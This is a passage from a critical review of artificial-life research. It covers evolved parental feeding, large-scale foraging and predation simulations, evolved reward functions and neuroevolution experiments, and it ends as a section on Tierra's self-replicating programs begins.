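| Any action except idling | Lose 1 more |
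| Eating a plant | Gain 20, up to a maximum of 200 |
| Reproducing | Lose 30; requires 85 units and a population below 2,500 |
| Feeding another agent | Lose 20, which the other agent gains |

An agent dies when its energy falls below zero. For its first 100 steps it is an infant and can't reproduce. Each child gets a copy of one parent's weights, with random noise of standard deviation 0.02 added.

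An agent sees the plants and agents in an 11-by-11-tile area around it, including which agents are infants and which are its own offspring. It can feed another agent only when standing next to it and facing it. Its inputs don't include its own energy or age, and it has no memory, so a parent can't choose to give food only when it has plenty.

### What a donated meal costs and what it buys

Suppose a parent has just reached 85 units. If it feeds an infant instead of reproducing, it drops to 63.9 units, counting the cost of the action. If it acts at every step and eats a plant every tenth step, it gains a net 9 units per plant, so it needs three plants, or 30 steps, to get back above the threshold.

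The 20 units of energy donated in a meal last 18 steps for an infant that acts at every step. Such an infant is born with enough energy for 59 steps but must survive 100 to grow up, so it has to find three plants or receive three meals. An infant that stood still would use only 10 units and could grow up without eating. But a controller that doesn't receive the agent's age as an input can't easily keep infants still and then make adults forage.

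The parent could also spend its energy on another child. A birth takes 31.1 units of energy and a donated meal takes 21.1, about 68% as much. When a share *s* of infants survive unfed, a meal is the better use of energy only if it raises an existing child's chance of survival by more than 0.68*s*. If 80% survive unfed, the meal would have to add 54 percentage points, which is impossible because it can add at most 20. If 20% survive unfed, it has to add only 14, so feeding should evolve where few infants survive without it.

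This calculation assumes that energy limits reproduction. When the population is at its cap, no agent can reproduce, so an agent gives up less by giving energy away. It's unclear how often the population reached the cap. The plants could sustain only about 545 agents that acted at every step, so agents in a population near the cap would have to idle much of the time.

### Making infancy harder

Taylor-Davies and colleagues couldn't set costs and benefits directly, as Waibel and colleagues had done for robots that shared food. Instead, they made life harder for infants and left it unchanged for adults. They varied one of these settings at a time:

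- Energy from food. At a setting of 0.5, an infant gets 10 units from a plant instead of 20.
- Success in eating. At 0.5, half of an infant's attempts to eat fail.
- Success in moving. At 0.5, half of its attempts to move fail.

The food handicap may increase the benefit of parental feeding. The paper describes feeding as a zero-sum transfer, so an infant presumably receives all 20 units of a donated meal. If so, an infant gets twice as much energy from a plant when its parent eats the plant and passes the energy on as when the infant eats it directly.

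To check that the handicaps worked, the researchers first ran the world for 100,000 steps without the feed action. They estimated infant survival by subtracting infants' share of all deaths from 1. For example, if infants account for 30 of every 100 deaths, about 70% of agents live to adulthood. Survival generally fell as the handicaps grew, though not smoothly. They then restored the feed action and ran 20 simulations of 500,000 steps at each setting.

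### Whom the agents fed

Feeding that evolves because it helps relatives should go mainly to relatives. But a high proportion of meals to offspring isn't enough evidence, because infants that move slowly stay near their parents and would receive many meals even from an agent that fed others at random. Taylor-Davies and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline:

selectivity = (meals to own offspring / all meals) − (times facing own offspring / times facing any agent).

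If 75% of an agent's meals go to its offspring, selectivity is 0.35 when offspring are 40% of the agents it faces and 0.05 when they are 70%.

Because the baseline includes adults, an agent can appear selective without favoring its own infants. Suppose an agent faces its own infants 400 times, other infants 100 times and adults 500 times. If it feeds all infants equally readily and never feeds adults, 80% of the meals it gives go to its own young. The baseline is 0.4, so its selectivity is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. A baseline that counted only infants would avoid this problem.

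### How well the benefit predicts feeding

For each simulation, the researchers estimated the benefit of being fed as the percentage by which fed infants outlived unfed ones. They then fitted straight lines relating this benefit to the logarithm of the amount of feeding per agent and to the logarithm of selectivity. They also compared amount with selectivity directly. The table gives the *r*² of each line, which is the share of the variation between simulations that the line accounts for. (This *r* is a correlation and has nothing to do with relatedness.)

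| Handicap | Amount and benefit | Selectivity and benefit | Amount and selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy from food | 0.312 | 0.138 | 0.806 |
| Success in eating | 0.138 | 0.043 | 0.848 |
| Success in moving | 0.297 | 0.247 | 0.862 |
| All three combined | 0.254 | 0.117 | 0.708 |

All the relationships were positive and statistically significant. But how much infants gained from a meal accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the amount of feeding and an eighth of the variation in selectivity, so it is a poor predictor of what any one population will do.

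The slopes were also very different. If the logarithms are natural and the benefit is in percentage points, ten more points of benefit go with about 24% more feeding but only 2% more selectivity. Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so the analysis can't have included any population that favoured its offspring less than the baseline without some adjustment.

The link between how much populations fed others and how selectively they did so is much stronger. If agents had fed others only because their networks tried every action now and then, populations that fed a lot would have been no more selective than those that fed a little. The link is therefore good evidence that agents aimed their feeding at the young, but it can't show whether parents were picking out their own.

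### Hidden offspring and scattered newborns

Help can reach relatives through kin recognition, the ability to tell relatives from others. It can also reach them through population viscosity, which means that individuals stay near where they were born, so help given to any neighbour tends to reach relatives.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues repeated the whole set of simulations once without kin recognition and once without viscosity. To remove kin recognition, they hid which agents were an agent's own offspring but still showed which were infants. To remove viscosity, they kept the offspring marker but placed every newborn on a random tile. Both changes weakened the links between benefit and feeding, but scattering the newborns weakened them considerably more, so the researchers concluded that viscosity mattered more than recognition.

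That conclusion goes too far, because scattering newborns also makes recognition nearly useless: parents would rarely meet their own offspring to feed them. An agent's view covers 121 of the 10,000 tiles, so only about 1% of newborns would land where their parents could see them. Hiding the marker still leaves a good clue to parentage, which is where the newborn appears. One passage of the paper puts newborns on the nearest empty tile, and another puts them on the tile the parent is facing. If the second is right, a parent that feeds whatever infant is in front of it just after reproducing will nearly always feed its own.

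The experiment therefore shows that parents and offspring need to be close together. To test whether kinship also matters, researchers could swap newborns between parents, so that every parent still had an infant beside it, but not its own. Feeding should then disappear if it evolved because it helped the parent's own lineage.

### Whether the meals lengthened lives

The benefit estimate has a serious problem because meals were not assigned to infants at random. Infants that live longer have more time to receive a meal, so they are more likely to be in the fed group.

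Suppose meals have no effect on survival and each infant has a 1% chance per step of getting one. An infant that starves at step 60 has had a 45% chance of being fed, while one that survives to step 100 has had a 63% chance, so fed infants will outlive unfed ones on average. If the chance is 5% per step, the figures are 95% and 99%. The few unfed infants are then mostly those that starved early, which makes meals look even more valuable. More feeding can therefore raise the estimated benefit, the opposite of what the regression is supposed to show.

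Fed infants may also have had other advantages. A parent with energy to spare may live where plants are dense, or have inherited weights that make it a good forager, and its child shares both the location and the weights.

The handicaps don't have this problem, since the researchers set them, and the simulations without feeding show that they made infancy harder. A regression of feeding on the handicap itself would be more convincing. An even better test would block some meals at random and compare the infants that missed out with those that didn't. Harder infancy probably does lead to more feeding, but the *r*² values don't reliably measure how strong the relationship is.

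### Parental care or altruism

Taylor-Davies and colleagues interpret the feeding as altruism that spread according to Hamilton's rule. They take the relatedness of parent and child to be 1 minus the mutation noise, or 0.98. But relatedness is relative to the population, so a typical weight change of 0.02 could be large or small, depending on how much the weights vary between agents. Relatedness can even be negative, as *Kinship underlies costly cooperation in Mosuo villages* explains, when two individuals are less similar to each other than to their local group.

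For a parent and child, a value close to 1 is still reasonable. Random noise is as likely to push a child's weights towards the population average as away from it, so on average the child keeps whatever distinguishes its parent. The comparison with the rest of the population matters more for the agents that lose out when the child survives, such as a sibling or cousin that might have eaten the same plants. Gardner and Barteškaitė (2025) note in *Choosy dispersal promotes the evolution of altruism* that this competition between relatives exactly cancels the advantage of viscosity in standard models.

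Two features of the 2024 world may have prevented this. Parents could choose to feed their own offspring rather than neighbours in general. The population cap of 2,500 also applied to the whole world, so when the population was full, a surviving child took a place that any agent's offspring might have filled, not only a relative's.

A more basic objection is that feeding one's own young may not be altruism. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, quote Hamilton's original definition, which measures an individual's personal fitness by its production of *adult* offspring. A child that starves in infancy doesn't count, so a meal that keeps it alive can raise the parent's own fitness. Taylor-Davies and colleagues say that feeding doesn't favour the parent's survival or reproduction in any way, but for reproduction this is true only if one counts births rather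 than adult offspring.

The earlier comparison between a meal and another child supports the same conclusion. A parent is equally related to the child it has and the child it might have, so relatedness doesn't affect whether feeding one or having the other is the better use of its energy. Relatedness would matter if an agent had to choose between having a child and feeding a cousin, but these agents couldn't recognise cousins, and the researchers varied only the difficulty of infancy, not relatedness. The experiment is therefore good evidence that parental care can evolve without a fitness function, but weak evidence about whether agents would evolve to help anyone other than their children.

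### What the designers supplied

The designers provided both the feed action and the marker that identified offspring, so evolution only had to connect them. Agents have even less to work out when the designer writes concern for relatives into their goals. Nowé (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning framework that gives each agent a genotype and a reward modelled on inclusive fitness, which counts effects on relatives as well as on the agent itself. The results in prisoner's dilemma games agreed with Hamilton's rule, but the reward already made helping relatives worthwhile.

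Taylor-Davies and colleagues believe they are the first to demonstrate kin selection among agents with evolving neural networks in a realistic ecology. This is true only in a narrow sense, because Montanier and Bredeche's robots had already evolved more restraint when their neighbours were more closely related, also without a fitness function. In *Evolution of cooperative strategies from first principles*, Turchin and Burtsev (2006) had also evolved neural-network agents that cooperated in attack and defence, provided they could perceive one another's heritable markers.

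Heritable markers can become unreliable, because unrelated agents may evolve to look alike. The offspring marker in the 2024 world was always correct, so infants could not evolve to get food by imitating another agent's offspring.

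## Larger worlds, 2024–2025

By 2025 Bejjani and colleagues could simulate some 60,000 agents at about 40 steps per second on one graphics processor. That was roughly 100,000 times as many agent steps per second as Yaeger's workstation ran for Polyworld in 1994. None of the evolving populations described so far had more than 2,500 agents in one world, so nobody knew whether much larger ones would evolve different behaviour or just the same behaviour more reliably.

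### Robots that agents could reprogram

The year before, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) in Oxford had used similar hardware to make *JaxLife*, a richer though not very large world. They wanted to see whether evolving agents would start to build up technology. The agents live on energy from the ground, under a budget like those of the earlier worlds, and can also use it to make the ground more fertile. They share the world with robots that don't evolve, use no energy, and act several times for each step an agent takes. Any message sent to a robot rewrites its program.

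Lu and colleagues programmed some robots by hand to patrol, carry agents and fertilise the ground. They also proved that on an unlimited map the robots could carry out any computation. The evolved behaviour was much simpler. In a world with 128 agents and 32 robots, both groups came to travel along the same diagonal stripes, where the ground became more productive. Energy use rose sharply, then fell when the stripes collapsed.

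Lu and colleagues call this rudimentary agriculture and tool use. The robots did help fertilise the ground during this period, but it's unclear whether the agents had evolved to program them to do this. An agent that sends messages for no particular reason also reprograms robots. Running the same world without robots would show how much the agents depended on them.

With 256 agents, the population exhausted its main food source and went through booms and sharp declines, though it never died out. The agents also almost entirely ignored one another's messages, which Lu and colleagues measured by how much a small change in a message would alter an agent's actions. In smaller populations this sensitivity rose gradually. That is weak evidence of communication, because repeated random mutation can enlarge the weights on an input even if the input is useless. Lu and colleagues left altruism and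 selfishness to later work.

### Sixty thousand agents without a score

Bejjani and colleagues made the world simpler and far larger, with up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells. Each agent has its own memoryless network, with about 22,500 weights in most experiments. There is no reward or fitness function.

Agents need water, energy and biomass. Biomass on the ground produces energy by photosynthesis. Agents carry biomass in their bodies and leave it where they die, so they can move it to places their descendants can't reach.

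The world in the beach experiment has both water and dry land. In one run on a 256-by-256 grid, the agents could sense resources but not direction. They wandered onto the land, couldn't find their way back to water, and died there. Each death left more biomass on land and less in the water, where the survivors lived. Eventually almost all the biomass was on land, and the last agent died at about step 185,000.

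Bejjani and colleagues then gave the agents a compass. The population shrank at first, as before, while biomass piled up on the beach. Some agents used the compass to drift into the corners of the map, where they were safer. At about step 150,000, some began to walk inland, eat, and walk back to the water, a behavior the researchers call mining. By step 200,000 they had cleared the beach, and the population lasted until the run ended at step 2,000,000.

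An agent without memory can still make the round trip by following a fixed rule, such as walking inland when it has plenty of water and towards the shore when it runs low. Results from other landscapes, all on 512-by-512 grids, suggest that such simple rules mattered. On an island or an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads to water, all eight populations with a compass learned to mine and survived. No such easy rule works around a lake or along a channel, and three of the eight populations there died out.

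The next table gives the beach results for four runs of each kind. A population that learned to mine and later died out counts in both columns.

| Width of world (cells) | Agents at start | Compass: learned to mine | Compass: died out | No compass: learned to mine | No compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
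| 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Populations without a compass lasted longer in larger worlds. They died out after an average of 66,000 steps at a width of 128, 146,000 at 256 and 845,000 at 512. At 1,024, all four populations survived to the end, although three never learned to mine.

Four runs are too few to estimate these chances precisely. Starting from the same seed also doesn't reproduce a run exactly, because a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences grow over many steps.

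### Whether large populations learned sooner

Bejjani and colleagues write in one place that small worlds produced mining sooner, and in another that large ones did. The individual runs show how both could seem true. Among populations with a compass that learned to mine, those in the smallest world started after 40,000 steps on average, compared with 58,000 in worlds 512 wide. But the smallest world's average covers only two runs, because the other two populations died out before they learned. Small populations die out if they don't learn early, so the ones that succeed look fast.

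An appendix handles this better by including the failures. It compares 192 runs at widths of 128 and 512, with and without a compass, and estimates an event's rate per step among the runs where it hasn't happened yet.

| Change | Rate of learning to mine | Rate of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Width of 512 instead of 128 | 6 times as high | 1/25 as high |
| Compass instead of none | 35 times as high | 1/33 as high |

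The 95% confidence interval for the effect of world size on mining runs from 3.6 to 10.2, so populations in larger worlds learned to mine sooner. Part of this effect may come from survival, because populations that die out can't learn, and the paper doesn't make clear when the analysis stops counting them.

### More chances or a different ecology

Bejjani and colleagues conclude that a world's size changes its ecology and doesn't just smooth out random ups and downs. They compared 4 worlds of width 512 with 16 of width 256 and 64 of width 128, with the same total area and starting number of agents in each set. With a compass, all 4 of the largest worlds and 15 of the 16 middle-sized ones produced mining, but in the smallest worlds mining was unreliable and many populations died out.

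I don't think this follows, because a large world needs only one success.

Suppose half of all small worlds produce mining. A world of width 256 has the area of four small worlds, so the chance that mining evolves in at least one of its four quarters is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 15 in 16. A world of width 512 has the area of 16, which raises the chance to 1 − (1/2)¹⁶, or almost 1. The successful agents' descendants can then spread to the rest of the map. The results are therefore about what one would expect if large worlds simply offered more chances for mining to evolve.

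World size also affects the amount of shore. If the shore runs once across each map, the 4 large worlds have 2,048 cells of shore in total, while the 64 small ones have 8,192. Agents in the small worlds live closer to land on average and probably strand themselves sooner. This could explain why even populations that never learned to mine lasted longer in larger worlds.

Other experiments kept the width at 256, which removed the difference in shape. Starting with 8,192 agents rather than 128 made no clear difference, because every population reached a similar size within 50,000 steps. Raising the share of cells that initially held biomass from 1/16 to 1/2 increased the peak population from about 1,600 to 5,400, and made mining more reliable and extinction rarer. So the number of agents a world can support probably matters, though more biomass also makes survival easier for each agent.

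Larger worlds also made up for unsuitable networks. In worlds 256 wide, every population with the smallest network (about 8,000 weights) died out, as did half of those with the largest (about 78,000). In worlds 512 wide, populations with either network consistently learned to mine. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that a larger population produces more mutations, and that a locally successful mutant takes longer to displace the rest, which preserves variety.

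### Attacks that nobody rewarded

Bejjani and colleagues studied predation in an all-ocean world with the attack action switched on. Attacks had a reach of nine cells, and the victims' biomass fell to the ground, where others could eat it. Some populations could see the 7-by-7 area around them, while the others were blind.

| Width of world | Vision | Mean population | Attacks per 100 agent-steps | Kills per attack |
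|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Sighted | 1,092 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| 128 | Blind | 869 | 1.1 | 0.86 |
| 256 | Sighted | 4,213 | 1.4 | 0.76 |
| 256 | Blind | 2,473 | 2.1 | 0.69 |
| 512 | Sighted | 16,345 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 512 | Blind | 7,323 | 4.5 | 0.38 |
| 1,024 | Sighted | 63,198 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| 1,024 | Blind | 22,788 | 6.5 | 0.24 |

The figures for blind agents at a width of 128 leave out one run in which the population died out and the last few agents attacked more than half the time.

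Sighted agents foraged better than blind ones, spending less time moving and more time eating. Sighted agents' attacks hardly changed as the population grew from about 1,000 to 63,000. Blind agents' attacks varied widely between runs, especially in smaller worlds. At a width of 256, their average ranged from 0.38 to 1.07 kills per attack. Some of the high values came from blind agents that gathered in dense clusters, where almost any attack hits another agent. Sighted agents almost never formed such clusters and may have evolved to avoid one another.

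Sighted agents averaged 1.5 attacks per 100 steps and 0.75 kills per attack, so attacks killed about 1.1% of the population at each step. In a stable population, this limits the average lifespan to about 90 steps. Bejjani and colleagues describe the agents as attacking infrequently and succeeding about 75% of the time, but killing wasn't rare at these rates. The success rate may also be below 75%, because one attack can kill several agents.

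It's also uncertain how well the sighted agents aimed. At a width of 512 they occupied about 6.2% of the cells, so nine cells picked at random would contain 0.56 agents on average. An agent that attacked at random moments would make about 0.56 kills per attack, not far below the observed 0.75. For blind agents, which were sparser, the same calculation gives 0.25, and the observed figure was 0.38. Much of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from crowding. But the calculation assumes that agents spread out evenly. If sighted agents kept apart, they aimed better than it suggests. Comparing the number of agents in front of attackers with the number in front of agents that chose not to attack would show how well the agents aimed.

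Varying the strength of attacks gives better evidence that selection shaped their use. Agents have at most 10 health points and start life with 5. A full attack removes 10, so it kills any agent. A half-strength attack removes 5, enough to kill a newborn but not a healthy adult. When Bejjani and colleagues halved the strength, each attack killed fewer agents, but agents also attacked much less often. Populations grew larger, and agents spent more time moving and eating. Cutting the strength to a quarter made little further difference.

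Unlike the predator robots of the 1990s, these agents earned no points for catching others, so they attacked only to the extent that it helped them leave descendants. The published measurements don't show whether the agents attacked more than random networks would, which is the test for aggression used here. They also don't show how many attackers ate their victims or whether the victims were relatives. Killing could help the attacker partly by removing a competitor for nearby food.

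### Hungry foragers that gather without food

Clusters can also form when agents cannot attack. Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2025), in *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System*, simulated 300 foragers among 400 patches of food. Foragers on the same patch each get less food because they split its yield.

An algorithm called CMA-ES evolved these agents' controllers by keeping an average controller and a range of variation around it. In each generation it drew 300 controllers from that range and gave one to each forager, and all the foragers foraged in the same world for 5,000 steps. It ran the same controllers from eight starting arrangements, scored each controller by the food its forager had at the end, and shifted the average towards the high scorers. After 2,000 generations, the researchers tested copies of the average controller. This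 is neuroevolution with a fitness function, and the agents never reproduced or died, so the results show what helps an individual forager score well rather than what would spread through births and deaths.

Some foragers travelled between many patches. Others circled beside one patch and crossed it only occasionally, which let it regrow. The published settings make circling worthwhile. An untouched patch grows by 10% per step up to a limit of 10 units, and a visit removes 30% of its contents. A forager that stays on a full patch gets 3 units in the first step, then 2.4, then 1.92, and never more than 15 in total. If it crosses the patch every fourth step instead, it gets 3 units each time, as long as no other forager visits.

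Chaturvedi and colleagues then put ten foragers in a world without any food. They gathered anyway, and the average distance to the nearest neighbour settled at about 17 units, compared with about 36 when the foragers couldn't sense one another. The controllers had probably learned to approach other foragers because, in training, another forager could be a sign of food nearby.

Hungrier foragers gathered more closely. Two of the controller's 40 internal neurons tracked how much food a forager had stored. To test whether these neurons affected behaviour, Chaturvedi and colleagues placed a stationary forager 50 units in front of a moving one and forced the two neurons to signal hunger.

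| Food stored by the moving forager | Steps to reach the other, neurons left alone | Steps to reach the other, neurons signalling hunger |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,411 | 86 |
| 25 | 3,192 | 507 |
| 30 | 8,476 | 627 |
| 35 | Not within 10,000 | 709 |

The neurons therefore helped cause the approach, although the size of the effect varied when the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds. A hungry forager went towards its neighbour because the neighbour might have found food, and if it had, the newcomer took a share. None of the foragers gained by helping another, although their gathering looks cooperative.

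## Inherited rewards and learning during life, 2024–2026

Most of the evolving agents described so far kept the same weights for life, so selection could act only on the behaviour they were born with. When agents learn, selection can also favour the ability to learn quickly, or rewards that lead agents to learn useful things. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a reward aligned with evolution if agents that maximise it also maximise their fitness. Ackley and Littman's agents inherited both their evaluations and their starting behaviour, which made it hard to tell how much each contributed. Newer experiments control more tightly what a child inherits.

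Evolution can reduce the amount of learning a network needs. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), unevolved networks needed an average of 1,597 rounds of training to master a task. After 4,000 generations of evolution, they needed 148, although no generation passed on anything it had learned. But the evolved networks may have started closer to the answer rather than become better learners.

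### Agents that inherit only a reward

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, gave every newborn a network with random weights, which then learned by reinforcement learning. A child inherited no behaviour from its parent, only two numbers that defined its reward at each step:

reward = *w*_food × meals eaten + 0.01 × *w*_act × effort of moving.

Both weights started near zero and could range from −10 to 10. Mutation usually changed them slightly and occasionally by a lot.

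Kanagawa and Doya's simulated world had no fitness function. Moving used energy and eating restored it. Hungry and old agents were more likely to die, and well-fed agents were more likely to reproduce. They ran the simulation five times with about 130 to 150 agents, for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations.

The food weight became positive in all five runs, usually above 4. The action weight became strongly positive in two runs and slightly negative in the other three. A negative weight makes sense because discouraging action saves energy. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a positive one gets newborns moving before they have found any food. That could matter a lot, because the average agent lived for 6,310 steps and updated its network every 1,024, which gave it only about six updates in which to learn.

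If both weights are 5 and effort runs from 0 to 1, a meal is worth 5 points and a step at full effort is worth 0.05. These agents ate about once every 1,000 steps, so an agent that always moved at full effort would get 50 points from moving for every 5 from food. It would learn mainly to keep moving and would come across food along the way, much like Polyworld's joggers.

The evidence for the food reward is better than the evidence for two stable kinds of action reward. If each weight were equally likely to be positive or negative, the food weight would be positive in all five runs only one time in 32, but a split of two and three, as seen for the action weight, would be the most likely result.

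Kanagawa and Doya also varied the food supply.

| World | Mean lifespan (steps) | Food weight | Action weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with dense food | 120,668 | Slightly positive | No clear trend |
| Food clustered in the centre | 74,318 | Hardly evolved | Hardly evolved |
| Food that moved from corner to corner | 6,794 | Much as in the standard world | Mostly negative in all five runs |
| Standard | 6,310 | Strongly positive | Strongly positive or slightly negative |
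| Large, with sparse food | 5,718 | Positive | Slightly lower than in the standard world |

They conclude that plentiful food weakens selection. That is probably right, but agents that live 19 times as long also have far fewer children in a run of the same length, so their rewards have fewer chances to change.

When some of the food was poisonous, the reward for eating poison became positive in most runs, even though poison reduced the agents' energy. The world held up to 120 normal items and 40 poisonous ones, so an agent that ate everything it met would gain at least five times as much energy as it lost. As a result, there was little selection pressure against rewarding poison. An evolved reward can therefore be well aligned with survival overall and still reinforce behavior that harms the agents.

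### Fear and company

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) added predators that also learned and evolved their own rewards. Each animal inherited two more reward weights, one for being close to a predator and one for being close to prey. In prey, a negative predator weight works like fear, and a positive prey weight rewards them for being near other prey.

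Fear often evolved, but in two of the five standard runs most prey evolved to like being near predators. In both, they also evolved a strong liking for one another. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that gathering in groups had replaced individual escape. This is supported by another run, in which the prey split into two lineages. One formed larger groups, while the other scattered and turned away from predators more sharply. The scattered lineage eventually became more numerous.

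Predators with larger mouths, which caught prey more easily, produced more fear and more liking for company in the prey. Stationary pits produced no fear, although falling into one drained 10 of the 10 to 20 units of energy that prey typically held. Kanagawa and Doya think active hunting explains the difference. But a predator also kills whatever it catches, while a pit often doesn't, so the experiment can't separate the effect of movement from that of deadliness. The liking for company isn't evidence of cooperation, since an animal may join a group purely for its own safety.

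### Passing on what a parent learned

Unlike Kanagawa and Doya's agents, those in Wu, Li and Yu's *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026) passed some of what they learned to their offspring. These agents used lookup tables instead of neural networks and could rest, harvest or divide. All 20 populations that inherited learned preferences filled at least 95% of the world, after 2,290 rounds on average. When the program instead made inherited changes of the same size in random directions, 18 of 20 populations reached that level, and the average was 7,160 rounds, counting each failure as 20,000 rounds.

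In a separate set of 20 runs, erasing newborns' preferences cut successes from 20 to 6, so inheritance seems to help largely by saving children from relearning everything. This may not hold for neural networks, because changing one weight, unlike changing one table entry, can alter behaviour in many situations at once.

### Neuroevolution Arena

In *Neuroevolution Arena*, Ge and Cheng (2026) directly compared evolution and learning in neural networks. Up to 10,000 cells live on a 100-by-100 grid, each with its own network. One sensing layer processes what the cell senses, and three decision layers choose an action. In the EvoEvo regime, both parts evolve. In EvoRL, the sensing layer evolves and the decision layers learn. In RLRL, both parts learn.

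The program's comparison is less clean than the names suggest. Cells still reproduce and die in RLRL. Their children inherit an average of what two parents have learned, except for the last layer, which starts at random. The program also averages the learning updates of similar cells and applies the result to all of them, so a cell can learn from another's experience, as in Neural MMO.

Much of the social behaviour is built in. When cells of different species touch, an inherited number, not the network, determines whether each one attacks or cooperates.

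| Contact | Result |
|---|---|
| Both attack | The cell with more energy wins |
| One attacks, one cooperates | The attacker wins |
| Both cooperate | The cell with less energy joins the other's species |

A cell cannot be killed if its species is less than half as numerous as its opponent's. "Cooperation" means that the weaker cell joins the stronger cell's species. The network can choose to give away half the cell's energy, but the program restricts the recipients to chemically similar neighbours. Learning cells earn a reward of 1 for winning a fight and a smaller one for staying near members of their own species, so any fighting or clustering among them is weak evidence of what would emerge without such rewards.

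Ge and Cheng ran each regime three times with a small network (about 12,500 weights) and three times with a large one (about 41,300), for 50,000 generations per run. With the small network, cells that learned lived more than twice as long as cells that only evolved, and scored about twice as high on the program's fitness measure. But the cells that only evolved maintained the largest population.

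The researchers then saved one controller from each of the 18 runs, turned off learning and mutation, and had copies of the controllers compete for space. Each combination of regime and network played 15 matches, three against each of the other five.

| Regime | Matches won with the small network | Matches won with the large network |
|---|---|---|
| EvoEvo | 11 | 2 |
| EvoRL | 9 | 5 |
| RLRL | 9 | 9 |

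With the small network, EvoEvo beat EvoRL and EvoRL beat RLRL. With the large network, the order reversed. Ge and Cheng treat this as a pattern in their sample, not a general ranking, and I trust it even less than they do. The same side won all three matches in only 4 of the 15 pairings, which is about what we would expect if every match were a coin toss.

The matches also don't show whether cooperation had evolved. Each result averages three setups, and the researchers made every cell cooperative in two and hostile in the third. They also turned off conversion. Another test, which killed 97% of a population to see whether it would recover, didn't distinguish the regimes either, because none of the 54 populations reached the required 5,000 cells.

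### Whether costly networks stay small

Learning may favour larger networks, which can store more, unless larger networks also use more energy. Yaeger's experiments on complexity in Polyworld couldn't test this because neurons and connections used no energy. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2025) tested it.

Each agent foraged alone on a 20-by-20 grid with ten edible and ten poisonous items, which it had to tell apart by colour. The colours changed with the season, and a world had between one and four seasons. Agents learned for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps before being scored. Children inherited their parents' network layout and initial weights, but not what their parents had learned. The researchers evolved 150 agents for 400 generations, with 20 runs for each number of seasons, both with and without a penalty for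 network size.

The penalty was 0.01 points per step for a network of the original size and rose in proportion to network size. An agent whose network doubled therefore lost one extra point per episode, the value of one item of food. This was enough to keep networks significantly smaller in all four worlds. The agents still foraged about as well as those evolved without the penalty, so some of the growth in the unpenalized networks was evidently of little use for this task.

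The number of seasons had no significant effect on network size when larger networks carried no penalty. When they did, more seasons led to smaller networks (a correlation of −0.43). Heesom-Green and colleagues take this as support for the expensive brain hypothesis, which holds that animals can have large brains only if they take in enough energy to run them. Consistent with this, agents in worlds with more seasons ate less well.

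I doubt this explanation, because these agents couldn't run out of energy. They lived equally long however little they ate, and an extra connection lowered the score of a poor forager by as many points as that of a good one. It seems more likely that extra connections were less useful when the colours kept changing. A world where agents can starve would be a better test of the hypothesis.

### When agents use information from others

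An agent can also avoid some learning by watching others. Charterton, Borg and Ekárt (2026), in *Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents*, asked under what conditions this would evolve. Every agent carried a beacon that showed how much energy it had, so a bright beacon might lead others to food. These agents didn't learn, because the researchers wanted to study evolution first, although the study's full title refers to plastic networks, which change during life.

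Researchers ran 20,000 simulations of up to 120 generations and counted how many produced an agent that reached a set foraging score. Agents that directly sensed the nearest item succeeded most often. Agents that sensed both items and beacons came second, and agents that sensed only beacons almost never succeeded. Another 50 runs of 1,000 generations, with agents that sensed only beacons, produced no successes.

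The task turned out to be too easy. Among the successful runs with direct sensing, 9 to 11% succeeded in the first generation, before any selection. A network only had to connect the position of the nearest item directly to the agent's movement, and the beacon just added inputs that the network had to evolve to handle. The study therefore shows that agents have little need of social information when they can easily find food themselves, not that it is useless. In the study by Chaturvedi and colleagues, where a neighbour could be a sign of food, hungry foragers did evolve to approach others.

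### Reading an evolved controller

Kanagawa and Doya could tell what their agents found rewarding from a few inherited numbers. It is harder to predict an agent's behavior from hundreds of network weights. Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026), in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, trained a second network to take a controller's responses to various inputs and produce a short formula that behaves the same way. The controllers had 300 weights and had evolved without a fitness function in a world of grazing agents.

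For one agent, the formula was

argmax(grass to the left, grass above, grass to the right, age).

In the formula, the agent moves in whichever of three directions has the most grass, but moves down if its age, on a scale from 0 to 1, is larger than all three grass readings. The formula matched 509 of the controller's 512 choices. It leaves out the agent's own energy and the presence of other agents, so these probably had little effect on most of the choices tested. But the formula is only an approximation, and the agent may have responded to other agents in some situations.

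This example came from a preliminary experiment, and other controllers may not be so simple. The main test began with 5.6 million agents from 1,024 runs and kept only 243, partly by requiring agents to make the best choice for gaining energy at least 75% of the time. These agents are probably easier to summarise than most.

The inputs were also random numbers rather than observations from the agent's life. With random inputs, age is the largest of the four numbers only a quarter of the time. For an old agent on bare ground, age would be the largest at almost every step, and the agent would keep moving down regardless of what was there.

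## Self-replicating programs, from Tierra to 2026

In the evolving worlds described so far, the simulation copies each agent's genome. Other researchers have built populations of programs that must copy themselves. Each program is a list of instructions in a computer's memory, and it reproduces only if running those instructions writes a second copy elsewhere. A mutation can therefore change how a program reproduces as well as how it treats other programs.

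The best-known example is Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built at the University of Delaware. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, reported that parasites soon appeared and that much of the later evolution consisted of programs exploiting one another. Self-replicating code does not always tend towards parasitism, however. In experiments from 2026, programs rarely stole from one another, and even in Tierra the success of parasites depended on how the system shared out processor time.

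### Memory, processor time and death in Tierra

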